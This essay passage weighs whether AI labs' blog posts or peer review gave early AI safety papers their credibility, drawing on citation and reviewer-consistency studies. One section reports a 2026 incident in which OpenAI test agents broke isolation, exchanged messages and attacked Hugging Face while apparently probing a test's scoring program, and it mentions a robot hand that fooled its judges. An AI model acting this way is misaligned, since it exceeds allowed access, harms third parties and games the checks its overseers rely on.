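Defenders of the labs can point out that university researchers co-wrote some of the papers, but *Concrete Problems* was less independent of the labs than its title page suggests. Christiano, the Berkeley author, was to join OpenAI's staff in January 2017, according to the Asilomar biographies, which leaves Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford as the only one of its six authors without a present or imminent job at Google or OpenAI. A university's name on a paper also does not mean that the university has checked it. The interruptibility paper is a stronger case, since Armstrong worked at Oxford and UAI's referees approved it, but a co-author still cannot independently judge a paper he helped to write.

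Released code is a better defence, because outsiders can use it without trusting anybody. DeepMind's gridworlds meet this standard, but *Concrete Problems* had no code to run. OpenAI's original boat race falls in between. Its post promoted Universe, software that could connect a learning program to thousands of online games. Amodei told Wiblin that he had hoped to train an agent on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in another. By July 2017, seven months after the post, OpenAI was winding down Universe, which Amodei called "a little bit ahead of its time". The games and the learning programs did not run in sync, which made experiments difficult. Outsiders would have had trouble using Universe to check the post's suggestion that practice on many games might teach an agent to finish the race.

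The labs also published some of their failures. A company interested only in praise would probably not have published the robot hand that fooled its human judges, because that failure made the labs' own method look less safe. The boat race is weaker evidence of candour, since it supported the case for safety research. In both cases the lab chose which failures to show, so readers could learn that a failure was possible but not how many others went unpublished.

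Open Philanthropy's disclosures have the same limitation. They were unusually frank and let readers discount the funder's opinion, but they did not provide a second opinion from someone without a personal connection.

### The objection in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had therefore made the attack public before OpenAI could decide how to present it.

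Fortune reported on August 26 that OpenAI and two research organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, METR and Redwood Research, had each published an account. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also said the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

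OpenAI published its safety posts of 2016 to 2018 without accompanying outside reports. In 2026, readers could compare the company's account with those of two other organisations on the same day, without waiting for a volunteer to spend eight months rebuilding the experiment. But the agents were OpenAI's, so outside investigators presumably depended on OpenAI for much of the record. If all three reports drew on the same logs, their agreement about the number of agents is weaker evidence than three separate counts would be. METR also described its investigation as "brief". Outside reports like these can show that a company has read its own records fairly, but they are weaker evidence that the records are complete.

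OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) raises the problem of self-certification in another form. On October 6 the company published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Referees had not reviewed them and could not have done so quickly. If each manuscript had six reviewers, as most NIPS submissions did in 2016, the collection would need more than 4,300 reviews.

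Many of the manuscripts, however, include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anybody with the proof files and the free software can repeat the check without trusting OpenAI or having access to its model, so the charge of self-certification is much weaker for these manuscripts. Mathematicians still have to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, and decide whether the result is new or interesting. For the manuscripts without such proofs, readers are in much the same position as in 2016. OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

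Among the early safety papers, a computer could have checked only the proofs about interruptibility. It could have confirmed that Q-learning meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, but not that the definition describes what people want from an off switch, or that the five problems in *Concrete Problems* were the right ones to study.

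## Did publicity or peer review do more? Citations and experiments

Researchers credit a paper by citing it, so if companion posts did more for safety papers than referees did, we might expect papers with posts to have more citations than papers that only passed review. A citation shows that another researcher noticed the paper, and often that they took it seriously, but people also cite work to criticise it or to fill out an introduction. Citation counts are therefore a good measure of attention, a rough measure of credibility among researchers and a poor measure of soundness.

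### Eleven papers sorted by review and publicity

Four more papers from the same years help with the comparison. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, appeared at NIPS in 2016. It treats a person and a robot as partners in a task whose goal only the person knows. Two more papers appeared in 2017 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). *The Off-Switch Game*, by the same Berkeley group, examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues at the Australian National University and DeepMind, studies agents that receive false rewards. No companion post from a lab is known for any of these three. The fourth, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, is a research agenda that MIRI issued as a technical report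 in July 2016. MIRI announced it on its website, but this was not a lab's post because MIRI did not build AI systems.

| | Companion post from a lab | No lab post found |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed conference paper | Human preferences | Safely Interruptible Agents; Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning; The Off-Switch Game; Corrupted Reward Channel; Inverse Reward Design |
| Preprint or report | Concrete Problems; AI Safety Gridworlds; AI safety via debate; Iterated amplification | Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems |

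Nine of the eleven papers had either a lab's blog post or acceptance at a conference, but not both. The human-preferences paper had both, and MIRI's agenda had neither. To measure the effect of a post, we would compare papers that differ only in whether a lab wrote about them. But the papers with posts are mostly preprints and the papers without them are mostly reviewed, so any difference in citations could come from either publicity or peer review.

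The column on the right also mixes papers with very different amounts of publicity. "Safely Interruptible Agents" had no post from DeepMind but more than a hundred press articles, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote a post about "Inverse Reward Design". Comparing the two columns would test the effect of a lab's own post, not that of publicity in general.

### Why citation totals cannot settle the question

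Suppose the five papers with lab posts were also the five most cited of the eleven. There are 462 ways to choose five papers from eleven, so luck alone would produce this result only once in 462 times. Luck would then be a poor explanation, but the posts would not be the only good one. Amodei and Christiano each co-wrote four of the five papers with posts and none of the other six, so their involvement could explain the difference as easily as the posts could. The fame of OpenAI and Google could also explain it, as could the kind of paper. *Concrete Problems* lists five problems that almost anyone writing about AI safety might mention in an introduction, while a theorem about interrupted agents is useful to fewer people.

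With so few papers, the median citation count depends heavily on which ones are included, although medians are normally a sensible way to compare citations because one very famous paper can distort an average. If five papers had 40, 90, 200, 700 and 900 citations, their median would be 200. Leaving out the least cited would raise it to 450, while leaving out the most cited instead would lower it to 145. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the boat-race post should count as a sixth paper, or whether MIRI's agenda belongs in the comparison.

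The date of the count matters too. Engineers who train language models now cite the human-preferences paper for reasons that have little to do with its reception in 2017. Because it is the only paper with both a lab post and a place at a conference, a current total would make that combination look extremely effective. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (TAI means transformative AI) was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2020, before ChatGPT, so its counts avoid the worst of this problem. Its compilers collected the counts from Google Scholar with an automated tool that did not show when each citation appeared, so they could not separate early citations from later ones.

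They also warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Their database dates a preprint from its first appearance but changes the date if a journal or conference later publishes it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, had been available since at least 2017 but counts as a 2020 publication. This biases comparisons between reviewed and unreviewed papers, because a reviewed paper can seem to have collected in a single year the citations it gathered over several.

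A lab's name can affect which papers enter such a comparison. In the comments on the database, apparently Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, pointed to two papers from the same year with Dan Hendrycks as first author. The compilers had included one and left out the other, which had four times as many citations. The commenter wrote that the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that they had found most papers by asking safety organisations for lists and searching review articles, and had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers. They added the missing paper, though they doubted that it met their criteria.

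Comparing the labs' safety papers with ordinary machine learning papers instead would not help, because the topic itself affects citations. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the average AI safety article has 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. A safety paper with an average number of citations for its topic would therefore have about twice the average for AI as a whole, even if the lab wrote no blog post about it.

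### Newspapers and a strike

Better evidence comes from studies in which something other than a paper's quality decided who heard about it. A 1978 strike at the New York Times provided such a case. David Phillips, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, wanted to know whether coverage in the Times brought medical research more citations, or whether reporters chose research that scientists would have cited anyway.

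According to a UCSD press release (1991), Phillips first matched each 1979 New England Journal of Medicine article that the Times covered with uncovered articles of the same category from the same issue. The covered articles had 73 percent more citations in the first year after publication and stayed ahead in each of the ten years he examined. This result alone fits both explanations.

The strike made it possible to test whether the extra citations came from publicity or from the reporters' good judgement in choosing articles. For three months in 1978, the Times kept producing a reduced edition for the record but did not sell it to the public. Its reporters still selected medical articles, but hardly anyone read their coverage. If good judgement were the explanation, the articles selected during the strike should have gained just as many citations. Phillips concluded that they had not, and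 that the publicity itself had caused the increase.

The design is clever, but the evidence is weaker than UCSD's release implies by saying that the analysis "disproves" the alternative. The New England Journal of Medicine is a weekly, so only about a dozen issues appeared during the strike, and the Times covered only some of the articles in them. The release, which was itself meant to get news coverage for the study, gives no citation figures for the strike.

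Fanelli (2012), in *Any publicity is better than none*, tried to separate the same two explanations by comparing British and Italian newspapers. Coverage increased citations more in the United Kingdom than in Italy, which suggests that the number of scientists who could read the coverage mattered. This is weaker evidence than the strike, because British and Italian editors may also differ in how well they pick important research.

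Several other studies have found that researchers cite publicised papers more often, but have not shown why. *Effective communications strategies to increase the impact of environmental health research* examined 273 studies and found that those with a press release averaged 0.034 citations a day, or about 12 a year, while those without averaged 0.020, or about 7 a year. Physics Today's *Promoted physics studies are cited more* describes a similar pattern. But press officers and editors choose which papers to promote, and presumably try to choose good ones. Google and OpenAI also chose which of their papers to write posts about, so a similar citation gap could appear even if the posts had no effect.

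### Promoting papers at random

The best way to remove the effect of choosing which papers to promote is to pick them at random. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, did this with 11 scientists, mostly in ecology and marine science, who had large Twitter followings. Once a month for ten months, the organiser randomly picked five new articles from the one journal assigned to each scientist, who tweeted about one of them but not the other four. This produced 110 promoted articles and 440 controls.

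In the five journals for which the researchers had download figures, readers downloaded the promoted articles 3.9 times as often as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as often the day after. Three years later, the promoted articles still had about twice as many tweets, but they had only 7 percent more citations in one database and 12 percent more in another, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. The average tweet brought 18 people to the article, so few people could have gone on to cite it as a result.

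Branch and colleagues also summarise four earlier experiments. The table compares them with theirs.

| Trial | Papers | Promotion | Effect on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International Journal of Public Health* | 130, half promoted | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65 after two years; not significant |
| ESC Journals study | 694, half promoted | Twitter, with a day of free access | 12 percent more; not significant after a correction |
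| Thirteen Twitter accounts | Four tweeted each day | Tweets to a combined 52,983 followers | Gains of 3.1 against 0.7 in a year; disputed |
| *Cephalalgia* | 24 promoted, 24 controls | Press releases, graphics, social media, news outlets, blogs and Wikipedia | 11 to 19 percent more, depending on the database |
| Branch and colleagues | 110 promoted, 440 controls | One tweet by a well-known scientist | 7 to 12 percent more after three years; not significant |

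The third trial reported by far the largest effect, but an outside team reanalysed it and found no benefit. The original team stands by its result.

The trial at *Cephalalgia*, a journal about headaches, is the closest of these to what Google and OpenAI did in 2016, because it combined press releases and pictures with outreach to news sites and blogs. After two years the promoted papers averaged 55.6 on Altmetric, a service that measures online attention, compared with 8.1 for the controls. The difference in citations was much smaller, and statistically significant in two of the three databases the researchers checked. At the highest estimate, 19 percent, a paper that would otherwise have had 200 citations would have 238. A gain of that size could not explain why only some safety papers became famous.

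These trials promoted ordinary papers, many of little interest outside their specialty. A post about a robot learning backflips had wider appeal. OpenAI's posts also explained the work in plain language, linked to code and, in the case of debate, let readers play a game. No trial seems to have randomly assigned posts like these, so their effect could be larger than these trials suggest. But the trials make it hard to infer credibility from attention, since even a sevenfold difference in online attention came with a much smaller difference in citations.

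### Machine learning papers on Twitter

Machine learning researchers publish faster than ecologists and spend more time on social media, so publicity may affect them differently. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied papers shared by two Twitter accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that specialise in new machine learning research. Between December 2018 and October 2023, the accounts shared more than 8,000 papers that the researchers could analyse.

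Weissburg and colleagues paired each paper the two accounts shared with an unshared one from the same year and the same conference or journal, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors, because they could not randomize which papers were shared. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. The medians for Komatsuzaki were 31 and 12. According to the abstract, the shared papers' medians were two to three times higher, but AK's was only 1.7 times higher.

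AK and Komatsuzaki may choose better papers, which would attract more citations even without their tweets. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared referees' scores for 939 of the pairs, about one in eight, and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. They then used the scores to correct their estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 percent of shared papers have more citations than the typical paper, compared with 45 percent of their partners, a gap of 15 percentage points. Suppose also that 54 percent of shared papers have better review scores than the typical paper, compared with 50 percent of their partners. A tweet should not affect review scores, so this gap of 4 points presumably reflects better papers. Subtracting it leaves 11 points as the estimated effect of sharing.

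Before this correction, sharing seemed to raise a paper's chance of being in the more cited half by 19 percentage points and in the top tenth by 9. The corrected estimates were smaller but still clearly above zero. The method works only if the hidden qualities that attract citations raise review scores as much as they raise citations. A referee may give a sound but dull paper a high score, while AK may pass it over for an exciting one that people will cite. In that case the correction would be too small, and the estimate would attribute to sharing some citations that exciting papers would have received anyway.

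These results could differ from those of Branch and colleagues because tweets matter more in machine learning, where researchers have thousands of new papers to choose from. They could also differ because matching did not remove all the effects of two people choosing which papers to share. Because of that choice, the comparison that produced the medians of 24 and 14 was not an experiment.

Weissburg and colleagues also studied a different kind of publicity. They chose accounts that did not focus on promoting their owners' own work, whereas in a companion post, a lab promotes its own paper. An enthusiastic tweet from AK is more like Etzioni's praise for *Concrete Problems* than like Olah's post about it. Only five of the shared papers date from before 2018, so the study provides almost no evidence about how researchers found papers in 2016 and 2017.

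### The same paper before two committees

If referees' decisions depend partly on luck, acceptance should count for less as a sign of quality. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NIPS programme in 2014, tested whether they do by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. They revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The conference, by then called NeurIPS, repeated the experiment with more papers in 2021, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

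| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees' decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| One committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| One committee's rejected papers that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23 percent disagreement rate understates how often the committees differed over accepted papers, because it counts all submissions, most of which both committees rejected. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that a stricter conference would have been even more arbitrary. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers its committees chose for special presentations, one committee would have accepted 29 of the duplicated papers and the other 25, with only three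 in common.

In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49 percent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15 percent for a paper that one committee rejected. Acceptance at NIPS is therefore a moderately good sign about a paper, and rejection is weak evidence against it.

This matters most for the human-preferences paper, because only one of its three reviewers had clearly recommended it. Another committee could easily have rejected it, though the paper's own experiment would have been just as sound. The conference papers on interruptibility and off switches presumably had some luck too, although UAI and IJCAI did not take part in these experiments and their reviewing may have been either more consistent or less. We can infer very little from the lack of a conference publication for the debate and amplification preprints, since a good paper may be rejected or never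 submitted.

Cortes and Lawrence then asked whether referees had recognised the papers that later became influential. For the 414 papers presented in 2014, they found no significant correlation between the referees' scores and the number of citations after seven years. This is partly to be expected, because the committees had already rejected the low-scoring papers. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, those with higher scores had somewhat more citations, so referees seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Referees also missed some successful papers, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

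The result also raises a doubt about the study of Twitter accounts. Weissburg and colleagues used review scores as a proxy for the hidden qualities that attract citations. If scores hardly predict citations among accepted papers, they are a poor proxy, and controlling for them may remove too little of those qualities' effect.

The two experiments could have measured how many citations a paper gains from being accepted, because they identified papers on which committees were split. The organisers could have accepted half of these at random and tracked citations to all of them for several years. Instead, both conferences accepted papers that either committee wanted, except for a few with serious flaws. That was fairer to authors, but it left researchers without a comparable group of rejected papers.

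Experiments suggest that ordinary publicity has little effect on citations, if any, and that an intensive campaign may raise them by roughly a tenth to a fifth. The consistency experiments measure how reliably committees select papers, but not how acceptance affects a paper afterwards. Researchers have only a rough estimate of publicity's effect on citations and none of peer review's, so the evidence can't establish whether company posts or peer review earned safety papers more citations.

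### When referees know the authors

Publicity can also affect review if a referee learns from a companion post that a paper comes from a famous company. In the best-known experiment on the influence of authors' names, at the WSDM 2017 conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues showed some reviewers the authors' names and affiliations and hid them from others. According to *The present and future of peer review*, reviewers who saw the names were significantly more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies.

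The last group matters most here, because DeepMind and Google would surely have counted as top companies. The result is open to dispute. *The role of author identities in peer review* refers readers to criticism of the trial's design and statistical methods. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* notes that the organisers told authors about the mixed system in their call for papers, but did not report whether they had also told reviewers. Reviewers who knew someone was watching for favouritism might have tried harder to avoid it, in which case the true bias would be larger.

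The WSDM result would apply to a safety paper at NIPS only if the reviewers had learned who wrote it, for example from a preprint. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined whether an early preprint helps a paper, using 10,297 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) from 2018 to 2022. ICLR suited the study because it also publishes its decisions on rejected papers. They matched 1,486 papers that were on arXiv before the review deadline with similar papers that were not.

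Elazar and colleagues corrected for quality in the opposite way to Weissburg and colleagues. They compared acceptance rates and subtracted the difference in later citations, assuming that posting a paper early does not bring it more citations within a fixed period. They made nine estimates, varying how long they counted citations and how many a paper needed to qualify as highly cited. The effect on acceptance was below 4 percentage points in seven of the nine, and in four it was not statistically significant. They also found no significant sign that early preprints helped authors from highly ranked institutions more than others.

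If posting a preprint early rarely changes the decision, the preprint alone probably did not get the human-preferences paper accepted. But most early preprints get little notice, and reviewers may never see them. This paper was covered in two company posts and a report in The Register, which were much harder to miss. The average effect for 1,486 preprints does not show what happens to the few that become news. An experiment on those would need a conference to let companies publicise some papers and not others.

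The bias at WSDM and the small effect at ICLR are compatible. Reviewers may favour famous companies when the review form shows the company's name, while few learn the name from arXiv. If so, a companion post could influence a decision mainly by revealing the company's name to reviewers, which the conference's rules were meant to prevent.

### Would arXiv accept Concrete Problems today?

In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors could post their paper on arXiv without a conference's approval. On October 31, 2025, arXiv announced in a blog post, *Attention Authors*, that its computer science section considers review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review and a journal or conference has accepted them. Authors have to send proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv would probably reject a paper without it.

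arXiv's stated reason, quoted in HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, was that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially papers without new research results, and that submissions had risen particularly sharply in computer science. According to the same article, arXiv had previously accepted review and position papers at its moderators' discretion, so *Concrete Problems* may not have had an automatic right to appear there even in 2016.

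It would probably fall under the new rule, because it combines a literature review with a research agenda. A sympathetic moderator might count its detailed list of proposed experiments as a research contribution, but a moderator who has to sort thousands of submissions would more likely see a long paper that surveys a field and argues for a set of priorities. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* would fall under the rule by its title alone. The preprints on gridworlds, debate and amplification would not, because they report experiments.

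Amodei and his co-authors would then have had to find a conference. That may have been harder for an argumentative paper in 2016 than it is now. The article by Weissburg and colleagues, for example, is labelled a position paper and appeared in the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Amodei's group would also have had to wait for a decision, and because review committees often disagree, a good agenda might have needed more than one submission.

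Despite the delay, Google or OpenAI could have put the PDF on its own website on June 21, next to the post that explained it, and journalists would have had the same five problems to write about. Other researchers could still have read and cited the paper, but they would have had to download it from a company instead of a server that universities trust. The rule was intended to give peer review more weight, but it would have left the companies' websites as the only source of the paper until a conference accepted it.
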